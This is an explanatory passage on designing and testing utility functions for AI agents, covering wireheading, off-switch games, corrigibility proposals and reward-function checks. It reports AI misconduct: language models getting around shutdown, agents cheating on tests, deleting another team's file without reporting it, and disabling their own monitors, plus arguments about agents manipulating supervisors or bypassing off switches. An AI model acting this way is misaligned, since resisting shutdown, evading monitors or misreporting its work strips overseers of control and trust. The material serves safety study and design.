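Ring and Orseau argued that three kinds of agent would use the box: one that maximizes a reward signal, one that pursues a goal defined by its observations, and one that tries to predict its next observation. They argued that an agent that seeks only knowledge would not consistently use it. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

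His remedy has two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment by choosing, from all the programs that could have produced its history h of actions and observations, the program q with the highest P(h | q) · ρ(q), where ρ favors shorter programs. It then scores what the model implies about the world:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, and u_q scores it. If the only hidden state that matters is whether a runaway is under way, the sum for continuing after a high reading is 95.5, as before. Because h includes the agent's own actions, a good model predicts a normal display after a reset whether or not the reaction is out of control, so the agent learns nothing from the display. Hibbard compares this to watching a film, which changes what the viewer sees but not what the viewer believes about the real world.

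### When the model is wrong or still being learned

This protection fails if the model treats the normal display after a reset as an independent reading. The agent then wrongly estimates, by the earlier calculation for two sensors that disagree, that the chance of a runaway has fallen to 0.24% and that continuing is worth 99.76. It resets the sensor and gets a true expected utility of 95.5, even though its utility function scores the right thing. To correct the model, an engineer has to give it data from real or simulated runaways during which somebody reset the sensor.

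If the agent learns its model from scratch, the designer has to write the utility function before knowing what the model will contain. Hibbard suggests describing what to look for, in words, images or measurements, and having the agent match the description to some structure in the model. The match may fail, leaving the agent with nothing to maximize, or it may pick out the wrong structure. If the only record of past runaways is the sensor's own log, a variable for the display fits that record perfectly. A variable for the reaction fits it less well, because the sensor misses 5% of runaways and gives false alarms, so the agent scores the display instead of the reaction. Hibbard gives two examples but no general proof, and accepts that his method won't work in every environment.

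In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied an agent that also has to learn the utility function. *Wireheading* is tampering with one's own reward, and the name comes from rats that neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centers. In their model, the owner sees the true state and sends a reward equal to its utility, but the agent receives this reward through a channel it may have altered.

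Suppose the owner approves a batch by switching on a light, which is worth 1 to the agent. The agent gives a 50% chance that the owner will approve this batch, so shipping it honestly is worth 0.5. The agent could also ship it and rig the light to come on regardless. If the agent treats the light as evidence of what the owner wants, it expects to conclude that the owner approves, so rigging the light seems to be worth 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further restrictions, such an agent assigns each action the same value that a reward-maximizing agent would.

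They therefore restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent has two ways of predicting the reward in a state: B, its forecast of the signal it will receive, and C, its forecast of the owner's true judgment. It may take an action only if the two forecasts agree in every state the action could lead to. Shipping honestly passes, with 50% on both. Rigging the light fails, because the agent is certain of the signal but only 50% sure of the judgment. Among the permitted actions, the value of an action a reduces to

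V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

summed over states s and candidate utility functions u. The reward signal has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. The designer also doesn't have to list the ways of tampering in advance.

The proof covers one action followed by one reward, but the reactor's agent acts forty times per batch. The proof also assumes that B and C agree whenever nobody has tampered with the signal, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to build beliefs that reliably meet this condition. If the agent's two forecasts share an error, it can still accept a bad action. It can also accept an action that damages the light so that it comes on at random half the time, because both forecasts stay at 50%. The agent has no incentive to do this, but if it did, it would then learn from a meaningless light. Everitt and Hutter rule out this case by assuming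 that an agent never corrupts its signal by accident.

### Paying the agent to stop

An agent whose utility function scores the true state of the world may still resist a stop signal. If it expects to finish a good batch, stopping makes that state worse by its own reckoning. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment that found such resistance in language models. Schlatter and colleagues gave the models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around the shutdown mechanism and kept working. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers intend the system prompt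 to take precedence.

A mechanical safeguard can be enough for a machine with limited abilities. Holtman (2020) points out in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* that a self-driving car can have an emergency switch that none of its own motors can damage or block. The reactor's designer should likewise wire the stop button straight to the cooling valves. Protecting the signal gets harder as the agent gains more ways to act, such as using a network connection or talking to the operators.

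A designer might instead give the agent a bonus for being stopped. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent and the bonus is also 10. The agent then has no reason to prefer either outcome. But if the price of the product rises and the task becomes worth 12, the agent loses 2 by stopping and will resist if resisting loses it less than 2. If the task's value falls to 8, the agent gains 2 from being stopped and has a reason to provoke a stop, perhaps by setting off an alarm.

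Holtman simulated this balance with an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps and can predict the future perfectly. At each step it either builds ten cars or uses a tenth of its capacity to lobby the public. Each petrol car earns 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points afterwards. Each electric car earns 1 point. Without lobbying, people press the button after six steps, but the agent lobbies to delay the press. Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars after the press. The agent still lobbied for delay at 1.5 points and lobbied for an earlier press at 2.5. It stopped lobbying only when the reward was exactly 2.0.

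Under *utility indifference*, proposed by Stuart Armstrong, the agent calculates its own bonus when someone presses the button. The bonus equals the expected utility of carrying on, so it is 12 for a task worth 12. The agent therefore has no reason to influence the button or bargain over the bonus.

But an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working. It would cut the button's cable to save 0.1 points of effort on another job. Nate Soares and colleagues, who introduced the problem as *corrigibility* in 2015, wanted an agent that shuts down on command, neither prevents nor causes the command, builds only machines that also obey it, and otherwise does its job well. They proved that the designs they considered, including versions of indifference, fail the requirement about building other machines.

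Holtman's design adds a corrective layer to the utility function, and he proves that the design meets all five requirements in a large class of simplified worlds without hostile forces. He later found an agent that met every requirement but was still less open to correction than its designer would want.

### Two theorems about the stop button

Thornley proved two theorems that explain why the balance is so hard to strike, and Benavoli and colleagues restate them. The first is that an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it to be pressed will try to cause that. The second is that an agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

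For example, in the task worth 8, 10 or 12, a useful agent prefers 12 to 10 and 10 to 8. If its preferences are complete and it is indifferent between a stop and finishing at 10, it must prefer finishing at 12 to a stop, and a stop to finishing at 8. The better an agent distinguishes between results, the fewer of them it can rank equal to a stop.

Designers can remove the agent's reason to silence a stop signal in several ways. The agent can treat the person's decision to stop it as information about what is good, rank obedience above every task, or have incomplete preferences.

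### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes the first approach. In it, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but isn't certain what that is, so it doesn't know how much its plan is worth to them. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

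Suppose the plan is worth +40 or −60 with equal probability. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = −10. If the robot waits, a person who knows the plan's true worth allows it when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 20. The next best option, switching off, is worth 0. The gain of 20 is a value of information, like the gain from a second sensor, except that the robot gets the information from the person's decision to allow or stop the plan.

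Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. The result requires the robot to see the person's choice as connected to the plan's worth. A robot that expects stops to arrive at random has nothing to gain by waiting.

People make mistakes, though. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth

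0.5 × 40 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × 60 × e = 20 − 50e.

This falls to 0 when e is 40%, and above that the robot does better by switching itself off. The robot tolerates fewer errors as it becomes more confident in its plan.

| Chance that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | 20 | 40% |
| 90% | 30 | 36 | 14% |
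| 99% | 39 | 39.6 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 0% |

In the last three rows, the alternative to waiting is to act without permission, so a robot that is 99% sure of its plan will bypass anyone it expects to be wrong more than about one time in 67. Sometimes that is right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

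They also consider people who err mostly when little is at stake. In their formula, the person allows a plan of worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. When β is 20, the person wrongly stops the good plan 12% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 5% of the time. If the plan is equally likely to be good or bad, waiting is then worth 16.2, so the robot still defers.

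### When the agent starts with the wrong beliefs

The probabilities in the table are the robot's beliefs, and they may be wrong. Suppose the plan has an even chance of being bad, but the robot starts out 99.9% sure that it is good and believes that people err 5% of the time, so it doesn't ask. If somebody reaches for the switch anyway, Bayes' rule turns odds of 999 to 1 into (999 × 0.05) to (1 × 0.95), or about 53 to 1. The robot is still 98% sure that the plan is good and expects to gain 38 points by ignoring the person. The plan's actual expected value was −10 before anyone reached for the switch, and it is lower afterwards.

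The robot may also lack the right hypothesis. Suppose all its candidate utility functions concern output and energy, but the owner wants to stop because of a smell over the town. The robot can then explain the stop only as a mistake or as a judgment about output. More data won't help, because it can only shift probability between candidates that all leave out the smell.

Even correct beliefs may give a robot a reason to leave its off switch working only for a time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting for the owner's decision shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain of what the owner wants. A robot that has watched its owner for years may be nearly certain, and then even a small rate of error by the owner is a reason to bypass the switch. Holtman adds that an agent that learns its goals from people has an incentive to manipulate them into teaching it easier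 ones.

Developers can make the problem worse by making people choose between answers they can't rank. A person may pick the first answer today and the second tomorrow, and the agent takes the reversal as a sign that the person is unreliable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an agent with no uncertainty of its own will then always avoid supervision. If people can say that two options are incomparable, they no longer appear to make mistakes and the problem disappears.

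*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that is sure of its goal and sees no value in correction. Any chance that people will override such an agent lowers its expected success at almost any goal, including making people happy. Concern for everyone's welfare gives the agent a reason not to harm the population, but only a weak reason not to manipulate its supervisors. Suppose three supervisors oversee an agent that serves a town of 30,000. If the agent adds up everyone's welfare equally, ruining all three supervisors' lives lowers the total by only 0.01%, so the agent still raises the total if acting without oversight improves it by more than that.

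Clark's figures assume that only the supervisors bear the harm and that the agent doesn't value having its errors caught. He acknowledges that the argument establishes an incentive, not what any system will do, and he agrees that a well-calibrated agent with real doubts would prefer to defer. The off-switch game therefore gives designers a reason to keep the agent's uncertainty well calibrated, but it is a poor substitute for a switch that works whatever the agent believes.

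### Putting the stop signal first

The agent can also rank obedience above the task, so that whether it obeys doesn't depend on its estimate of who is right. Benavoli and colleagues show why an ordinary bonus can't give obedience this priority. They assume that how much the person cares about a stop doesn't depend on the task, and vice versa, so the two utilities must add. A fixed utility for being off fails because the agent would either always seek a stop or always resist one. The utility therefore has to depend on the command, so the agent gets a bonus γ for halting when told to halt and for running when told to run, and nothing for doing the opposite.

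The bonus for obeying must exceed anything the agent could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus γ of 15 is enough to make the agent obey a stop signal when disobeying would let it complete one more task. But if it could complete two more, it could gain up to 20 by ignoring the signal. Any finite bonus is too small if disobeying lets the agent complete enough tasks. An infinite bonus makes every obedient option infinitely good, so the agent can't rank a well-run batch above a spoiled one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic ordering, with obedience first and task utility second.

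Strict priority worked badly for explosions because no two settings carry exactly the same risk. It works more easily for a command, because the agent either obeys or doesn't, and all the obedient options tie. Benavoli and colleagues contrast this with a strict rule against killing, which might keep a robot from ever driving to fetch coffee. They add that somebody has to make the stop safe, as a qualified pilot does when an aircraft's autopilot switches off. If a stop signal freezes the reactor's agent during a runaway, the cooling must keep running without it.

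Their model takes the command as given, so it doesn't cover an agent that influences which command it gets. An agent that persuades the operator not to press the button and then runs as told is perfectly obedient, and so is one that receives the stop command and halts. The two tie on the first entry, but persuasion scores higher on the second because the task gets finished. The problem of near-ties also returns if the agent can't be sure it will receive every stop signal.

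### Five scores with fixed weights

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi tries to close some of these gaps with separate scores for several kinds of good conduct. The agent maximizes the weighted sum of these scores.

| Score | What it measures | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waits for approval instead of acting or switching itself off | −1 or 1 | α₁ = 10 |
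| Switch access | Leaves the off switch as likely to work as before | −1 to 0 | α₂ = 8 |
| Truthfulness | Sends only true messages | −1 or 1 | α₃ = 6 |
| Low impact | Leaves the agent's ability to achieve various other goals unchanged | −1 to 0 | α₄ = 5 |
| Task | Does the job well | −B to B | α₅ = 1 |

The weights must decrease down the list and satisfy three inequalities, in which c_min is the smallest penalty, other than zero, that an action can incur for its impact. With B = 1 and c_min = −0.5, the example weights pass:

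- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, since 10 > 6 + 2.5 + 1 = 9.5.
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅, since 6 > 2.5 + 1 = 3.5.
- α₄ > (2B/|c_min|) · α₅, since 5 > 4 × 1 = 4.

Nayebi proves that for a single decision, an agent with such weights always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimizes its impact. It then does the task as well as these rules allow. The weights, unlike the bonus γ, can be finite because the task score can't exceed B.

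The third inequality is easy to break. If an action can have an impact of only 0.1, its penalty is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 points, while the task score can swing by 2. The agent may then accept the side effect. To prevent this, the designer would have to raise α₄ above 20 and increase the weights ranked above it to match.

Longer runs are a bigger problem. An agent that misbehaves now might gain enough later to make up for it, so Nayebi's theorem for many steps requires each safety margin to exceed

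2 · (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) · γ/(1 − γ),

where γ is now the discount. For the example weights the sum in brackets is 30, and the smallest margin, which belongs to low impact, is 0.5 × 5 − 2 × 1 = 0.5. The condition holds only if γ is below about 0.008, at which point the agent hardly counts the next step at all. With the reactor's earlier discount of 0.9, the right side is 540. Other weights don't help much. The first three must all exceed α₄, so with c_min at −0.5 no choice of weights satisfies the condition for a γ above about 0.06. Nayebi proposes clipping rewards when the discount is too high for the weights. An agent outside these limits may still behave well, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

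The scores also have to be accurate. For a single decision, the chance of a violation is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (planning error + 4 × scoring error),

where the Δs are the margins for deference, truthfulness and low impact. The example weights give margins of 1, 5 and 0.5, so the first factor is 3.2. To keep the chance below 1% with perfect planning, the scoring error has to stay below about 0.0008, on a total that can run from −30 to 17. This limit applies to the worst error in any possible situation, so a good average isn't enough.

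The design also needs a source for each score. For a language model, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the probability the model gives to a token that ends its output, truthfulness by checking statements against retrieved documents, and impact by distances between the model's internal states. The task score would come from an ordinary reward model. All of these are proxies. If the switch-access score comes from a lamp that shows whether the switch is connected, the agent has a reason to tamper with the lamp, just as the earlier agent had a reason to reset the sensor. Nayebi accepts that the risk of gaming now depends on how good these measurements are. He adds that existing checks on truth and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens and will need richer data for agents that use tools for hours.

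The design also relies on people to review the agent's actions carefully. An agent that waits for approval at every step needs someone to approve forty steps per batch, and an operator who always clicks "yes" provides no protection. Nayebi proves that obedience and benefit are independent by constructing a perfectly obedient agent that does harm because its supervisor approves everything.

### Leaving gaps between long and short runs

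Thornley proposes giving up completeness. The agent has ordinary preferences between histories of the same length but a preferential gap between histories of different lengths. It prefers a full run worth 12 to a full run worth 10, and a run that somebody stops halfway with 5 points to one stopped halfway with 4. It has no preference between a full run and a stopped one, and raising the full run from 10 to 12 doesn't create one, as it could if the agent were kept indifferent by a bonus for stopping.

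The gap alone doesn't determine what the agent does when an action changes the chance of a stop. The agent also needs a rule that compares its options one length at a time. Suppose blocking the button takes 1 point of effort.

| | If the run is full length | If somebody stops it halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 5 |
| Block the button | 9 | 4 |

Blocking the button makes a full run more likely but gives a worse result at each length, so the agent doesn't block it. An ordinary maximizer would block it if that raised the chance of a full run from 50% to 90%, because its expected utility would rise from 7.5 to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. Clark notes that his argument about overrides doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences, because it assumes a single scale.

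In 2024, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave this way. An agent could choose between shorter and longer runs, and it received less reward each time it repeated the same length. The agents learned to vary the length at random while still pursuing their goals effectively, whichever length they chose. This is some evidence that training can produce this behavior, though the agents were far simpler than a language model running a plant.

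If blocking the button takes no effort, neither blocking it nor leaving it alone is worse at every run length, so the agent may do either. If an explosion at the fifth check counts as a short run, the agent also has no preference between the explosion and a finished batch. The designer should therefore measure length by when somebody presses the button, and score an explosion as a terrible result in a run of the same length as the finished batch.

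### How often current agents game their checks

Current agents game the checks on their work at very different rates. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of *reward hacking*, which means cheating to complete an ordinary task. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a forbidden boundary. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Further scores come from a Ukrainian news report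 by InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so cheating on this scale isn't an unavoidable result of training capable agents. But even the lowest rate would mean eight cheats in every 1,000 jobs if it carried over to a plant. A plant owner also can't tell from an average over 25 scenarios whether a model would cheat in the one situation they care about. Models that learn to cheat during training may also go on to more serious misbehavior, as they did in research cited by InternetUA that Anthropic carried out in August 2026.

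The UK government's AI Security Institute also found cheating in its tests of hacking skills. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited. They didn't prompt any model to cheat, and they treat their figures as lower bounds because the program that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated, and when the researchers asked about it afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

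According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. The company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

A designer therefore can't rely on asking an agent whether it has interfered with a sensor. The plant needs a second record of the reactor, such as a pressure log on a separate computer, that the agent can't edit or switch off.

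## Testing the utility function and the finished agent

A designer can find many mistakes in a utility function before any agent uses it by scoring a few imagined histories and comparing the scores with what the owner wants. Other faults appear only in the behavior of the trained agent. If the agent is built on a language model, there may be no written function to inspect, so a tester has to work from the model's choices.

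### Eight checks on a written function

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out eight checks for reward functions, most of which a designer can run without training an agent. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw, while a failure on any of the last four is a warning that needs a closer look.

| Check | Sign of failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
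| 1. Look for hints | The function rewards a method, such as keeping the vessel cool, as well as results | Write the true function separately, then remove the hint or base it on changes in a potential function |
| 2. Compare rankings | One history outscores another that everyone considers better | Change the function to match the shared ranking |
| 3. Find the indifference point | The function accepts more risk than people do | Change the utilities until the accepted risk matches |
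| 4. Look for loopholes | A trained agent keeps misbehaving and scores more for it | Stop rewarding the misbehavior |
| 5. Look for missing attributes | Something people care about has no effect on the score | Add it |
| 6. Look for duplicates | Two terms count the same result | Split the terms and drop the overlap |
| 7. Ask where the weights came from | The designer adjusted them until an agent performed well | Change the function only to measure results better, and tune any hints separately |
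| 8. Read the full specification | The reward, discount, step length or ending conditions are missing | Write down all four, with reasons |

Of the 19 publications on self-driving cars that Knox and colleagues reviewed, at least 13 used hints, such as points for staying near the center of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A car that loses points for changing lanes has a reason not to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A real attribute such as fuel can also conflict with safety, but if its weight is right, the agent gives up safety for fuel only at a rate the owner accepts. No such rate exists for a hint, because the owner doesn't care about lane changes in themselves.

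The second check needs only two histories and strong agreement about which is better. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could score both histories under nine of the ten reward functions they studied in detail, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score. This can happen when a car earns reward for distance. If it earns 1 point per 100 meters and loses 20 points in a crash, crashing after 5 kilometers leaves it with 30 points, while a parked car has none.

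Double counting is easy to overlook when each term seems reasonable by itself. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car, though the collision penalty also covers injuries to other people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. The designer can limit the collision penalty to injuries and damage to other people's property, and let the repair penalty cover damage to the car.

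### How much risk the function accepts

A utility function can rank a successful drive above a parked car, and a parked car above a crash, but still score driving above staying parked when a crash is far too likely. The third check finds the *indifference point*, the level of risk at which a gamble scores the same as a safe default.

Suppose a successful 10 km drive scores +10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash halfway scores −50. If p is the chance of a successful drive, driving and parking are equally good when

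10p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

so p is 5/6. This means five successful drives for every crash. The car covers 50 km on the successful drives and another 5 km before crashing, so the function accepts a crash every 55 km. The general formula, when every crash happens halfway, is

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful drive.

With these scores, each extra point of penalty adds 1 km. A designer who wants at least 500,000 km between crashes therefore has to score a crash at about −500,000.

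Knox and colleagues applied this test to the nine reward functions and found that none required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the most cautious function would have scored driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a teenager. The comparison is rough, because the researchers estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. One of the nine functions was also written for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

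Developers might reply that a heavy collision penalty would teach a beginner agent never to move, because it still drives badly. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Both methods change only the training and leave the true function fixed.

On the reactor's scale, the indifference point is one explosion per hundred batches, or about one every three months at one batch a day. An owner who was comfortable with "a 1% risk" may want to reconsider the 99 after seeing the risk expressed this way.

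### What later surveys found

The reward functions Knox and colleagues described are now several years old, but later reviews found similar problems. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) report that most published driving rewards simply added up their terms. None of the publications they reviewed adapted the reward to the driving context, and nine left out passenger comfort. The simplest safety terms gave every collision the same penalty, whether the car bumped something at low speed or hit a pedestrian at high speed.

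The review found no general procedure for validating a reward function other than the eight checks. Abouelazm and colleagues considered those hard to apply to driving because nobody can check by hand every bad behavior a function might encourage. They suggested starting from programs that generate dangerous traffic situations. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that the usual safety terms are still too simple for real roads and proposes a risk-based term. In August 2026, Shi and Knox still listed loopholes, redundant terms and mismatched preferences as common pitfalls, but they relied on the earlier surveys and did not make a new count.

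Most designers also tuned their functions by trial and error. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done so, as had 92% of the 24 experts surveyed in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). A function tuned this way may work only with the algorithm the designer used.

Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent had to stay fed for as many of 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners. The experts chose the reward function, the learning algorithm and its settings. Of the experts, 68% fitted the reward function too closely to their own algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote one whose best policy was not the intended one.

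Booth and colleagues found that the experts typically scored how good each situation was, whereas a learning algorithm adds the scores up. Suppose being fed earns 1 point per step, being hungry but not thirsty earns 0.9, and being both hungry and thirsty earns 0. These scores rank the situations correctly, but if the walk between the food and the water is long, the agent can earn more by standing at the water and drinking for the whole run.

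### Measuring agreement with people's rankings

The second check finds individual disagreements between a reward function and a person. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn it into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks pairs of histories or lotteries over histories, the designer ranks the same pairs by expected reward, and the coefficient is

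(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the function's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The driving scores of +10, 0 and −50 come from an example in the paper. The example also includes a lottery with a 90% chance of a successful drive and a 10% chance of a crash. The lottery's expected score is 4, so the function ranks it above staying parked. If a person would rather stay parked but ranks the other five pairs as the function does, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

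The designer can calculate the coefficient without knowing the true reward function. The coefficient stays the same if all the rewards are multiplied by a positive number. It also stays the same if a hint based on a potential function is added, as long as the histories begin from the same distribution of starting states. But the coefficient gives every pair equal weight. A function that ranks 99 of 100 pairs correctly scores 0.98, even if its one mistake would lead an agent to blow up the reactor. A reviewer should therefore look at the pairs ranked incorrectly as well as the score.

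Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between reward functions for the food-and-water grid. Their success rate at picking functions that trained good agents was 41% higher when they had the coefficient than when they saw only the functions. The coefficient also cut the mental workload they reported by a factor of 1.5, and 82% of them preferred having it.

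Choosing between finished functions is easier than writing one. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and ranked 148 pairs of video clips, and each participant saw 15 of them. Five participants saw only the total reward their weights gave each clip. The other six also saw the coefficient, which updated whenever they changed a weight.

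The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights. The agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the participant had seen the coefficient and in 20% when they hadn't. With so few people, the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants who saw the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload, but they still adjusted the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 for the others.

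Because manual tuning took so much work, Muslimani and colleagues also used the coefficient as a training target. A count of agreements doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so they replaced it with a smooth function of the difference between two histories' total rewards. The function levels off, which limits the influence of one badly wrong label. On three simulated control tasks, reward models trained this way matched or beat those trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, they captured particular driving styles better.

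### Finding out whether the function or the training is at fault

A finished agent may misbehave because the utility function as written rewards the misbehavior, or because training produced an agent that pursues something other than what the function rewards. The first fault is called *specification gaming*. In one example from *Reward Function Design*, a program that earns points when its code passes tests replaces the tests with a line that always reports success.

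The second fault is called *goal misgeneralization*. Many training methods teach the agent to estimate the reward that will follow from each situation, and the agent judges its plans by that estimate. The estimate may be accurate in familiar situations but wrong in new ones. The agent can then competently pursue the wrong result even if the written function is flawless.

Knox and colleagues provide a test for whether misbehavior comes from the utility function or the agent. The tester takes a recorded history that contains the misbehavior, changes as little as possible to remove it, and scores both versions with the written function. If the bad version scores higher, the function probably has a loophole. Suppose the reactor's agent keeps running after a high reading. Under the written utilities, continuing is worth 95.5 on average and shutting down is worth 99, so the function is right and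 the fault lies in the agent. The tester should compare averages over many simulated runs, because a single reckless run may end well by luck.

An agent can go wrong under a sound function for several reasons, and each calls for a different experiment.

| Experiment | Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent the true probabilities | The misbehavior stops | Its beliefs |
| Train it for longer, or let it plan further ahead | The misbehavior stops | Incomplete learning or weak planning |
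| Separate the goal from whatever accompanied it in training | The agent skillfully follows the accompaniment | Training taught it a different goal |

For the last experiment, suppose a red lamp happened to light up in every runaway simulated during training. The tester can simulate a runaway with the lamp off and a safe reactor with the lamp on. If the agent smoothly shuts the reactor down whenever the lamp is on, whatever the temperature, it has learned to respond to the lamp. More training in the same simulator won't correct this, because the lamp and the runaway always occur together there. The designer has to add cases where only one of them occurs.

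In a small simulated world, a tester can leave out the trained agent, compute the best policy for the written function and watch what that policy does. Any misbehavior must then come from the function. Booth and colleagues judged the experts' rewards this way. In a larger world, the tester can at least record how the agent scores under its own reward function. Eight of the papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail used hints, and only three of those reported this score. In the other five, it was harder for readers to tell how much the reward contributed to collisions and how much poor learning did.

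Testers can also look for loopholes before training by editing an agent's output and checking how the score changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does this for a model that answers medical questions and earns points for each item on a checklist. The researchers altered an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by only about one point, so larger changes were unlikely to be noise. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the score a lot, which is a loophole. Recommending a risky test that the patient didn't need lost no points because no item on the checklist forbade it, so the scoring was missing an attribute.

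Hints that reward steps toward the goal need the same tests, because an agent may wait forever at a rewarded step, as Marklund and colleagues' agent does. A tester can compare the scores of a history that stays at that step and one that finishes the job. The designer should repeat all these tests after upgrading the agent, since a more capable one may find a loophole that the earlier version missed.

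### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

For an agent built on a language model, a tester can offer the model choices and look for utilities that would explain them. The largest study of this kind, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models on 500 outcomes described in words, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. For each question, the model had to say which of two outcomes it preferred, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because order can affect the answer.

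They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with a standard deviation σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the fitted utilities predict choices that the researchers held back, a single ranking explains the model's answers well.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. Larger models also came closer to expected utility when they ranked lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities mispredicted the other answers.

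GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference when asked directly. A designer therefore can't rely on a model's own account of its values. But the utilities were fitted to answers about imagined states of the world, and a model that ranks such states consistently may still weigh risks inconsistently when it acts.

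### Choices about risk

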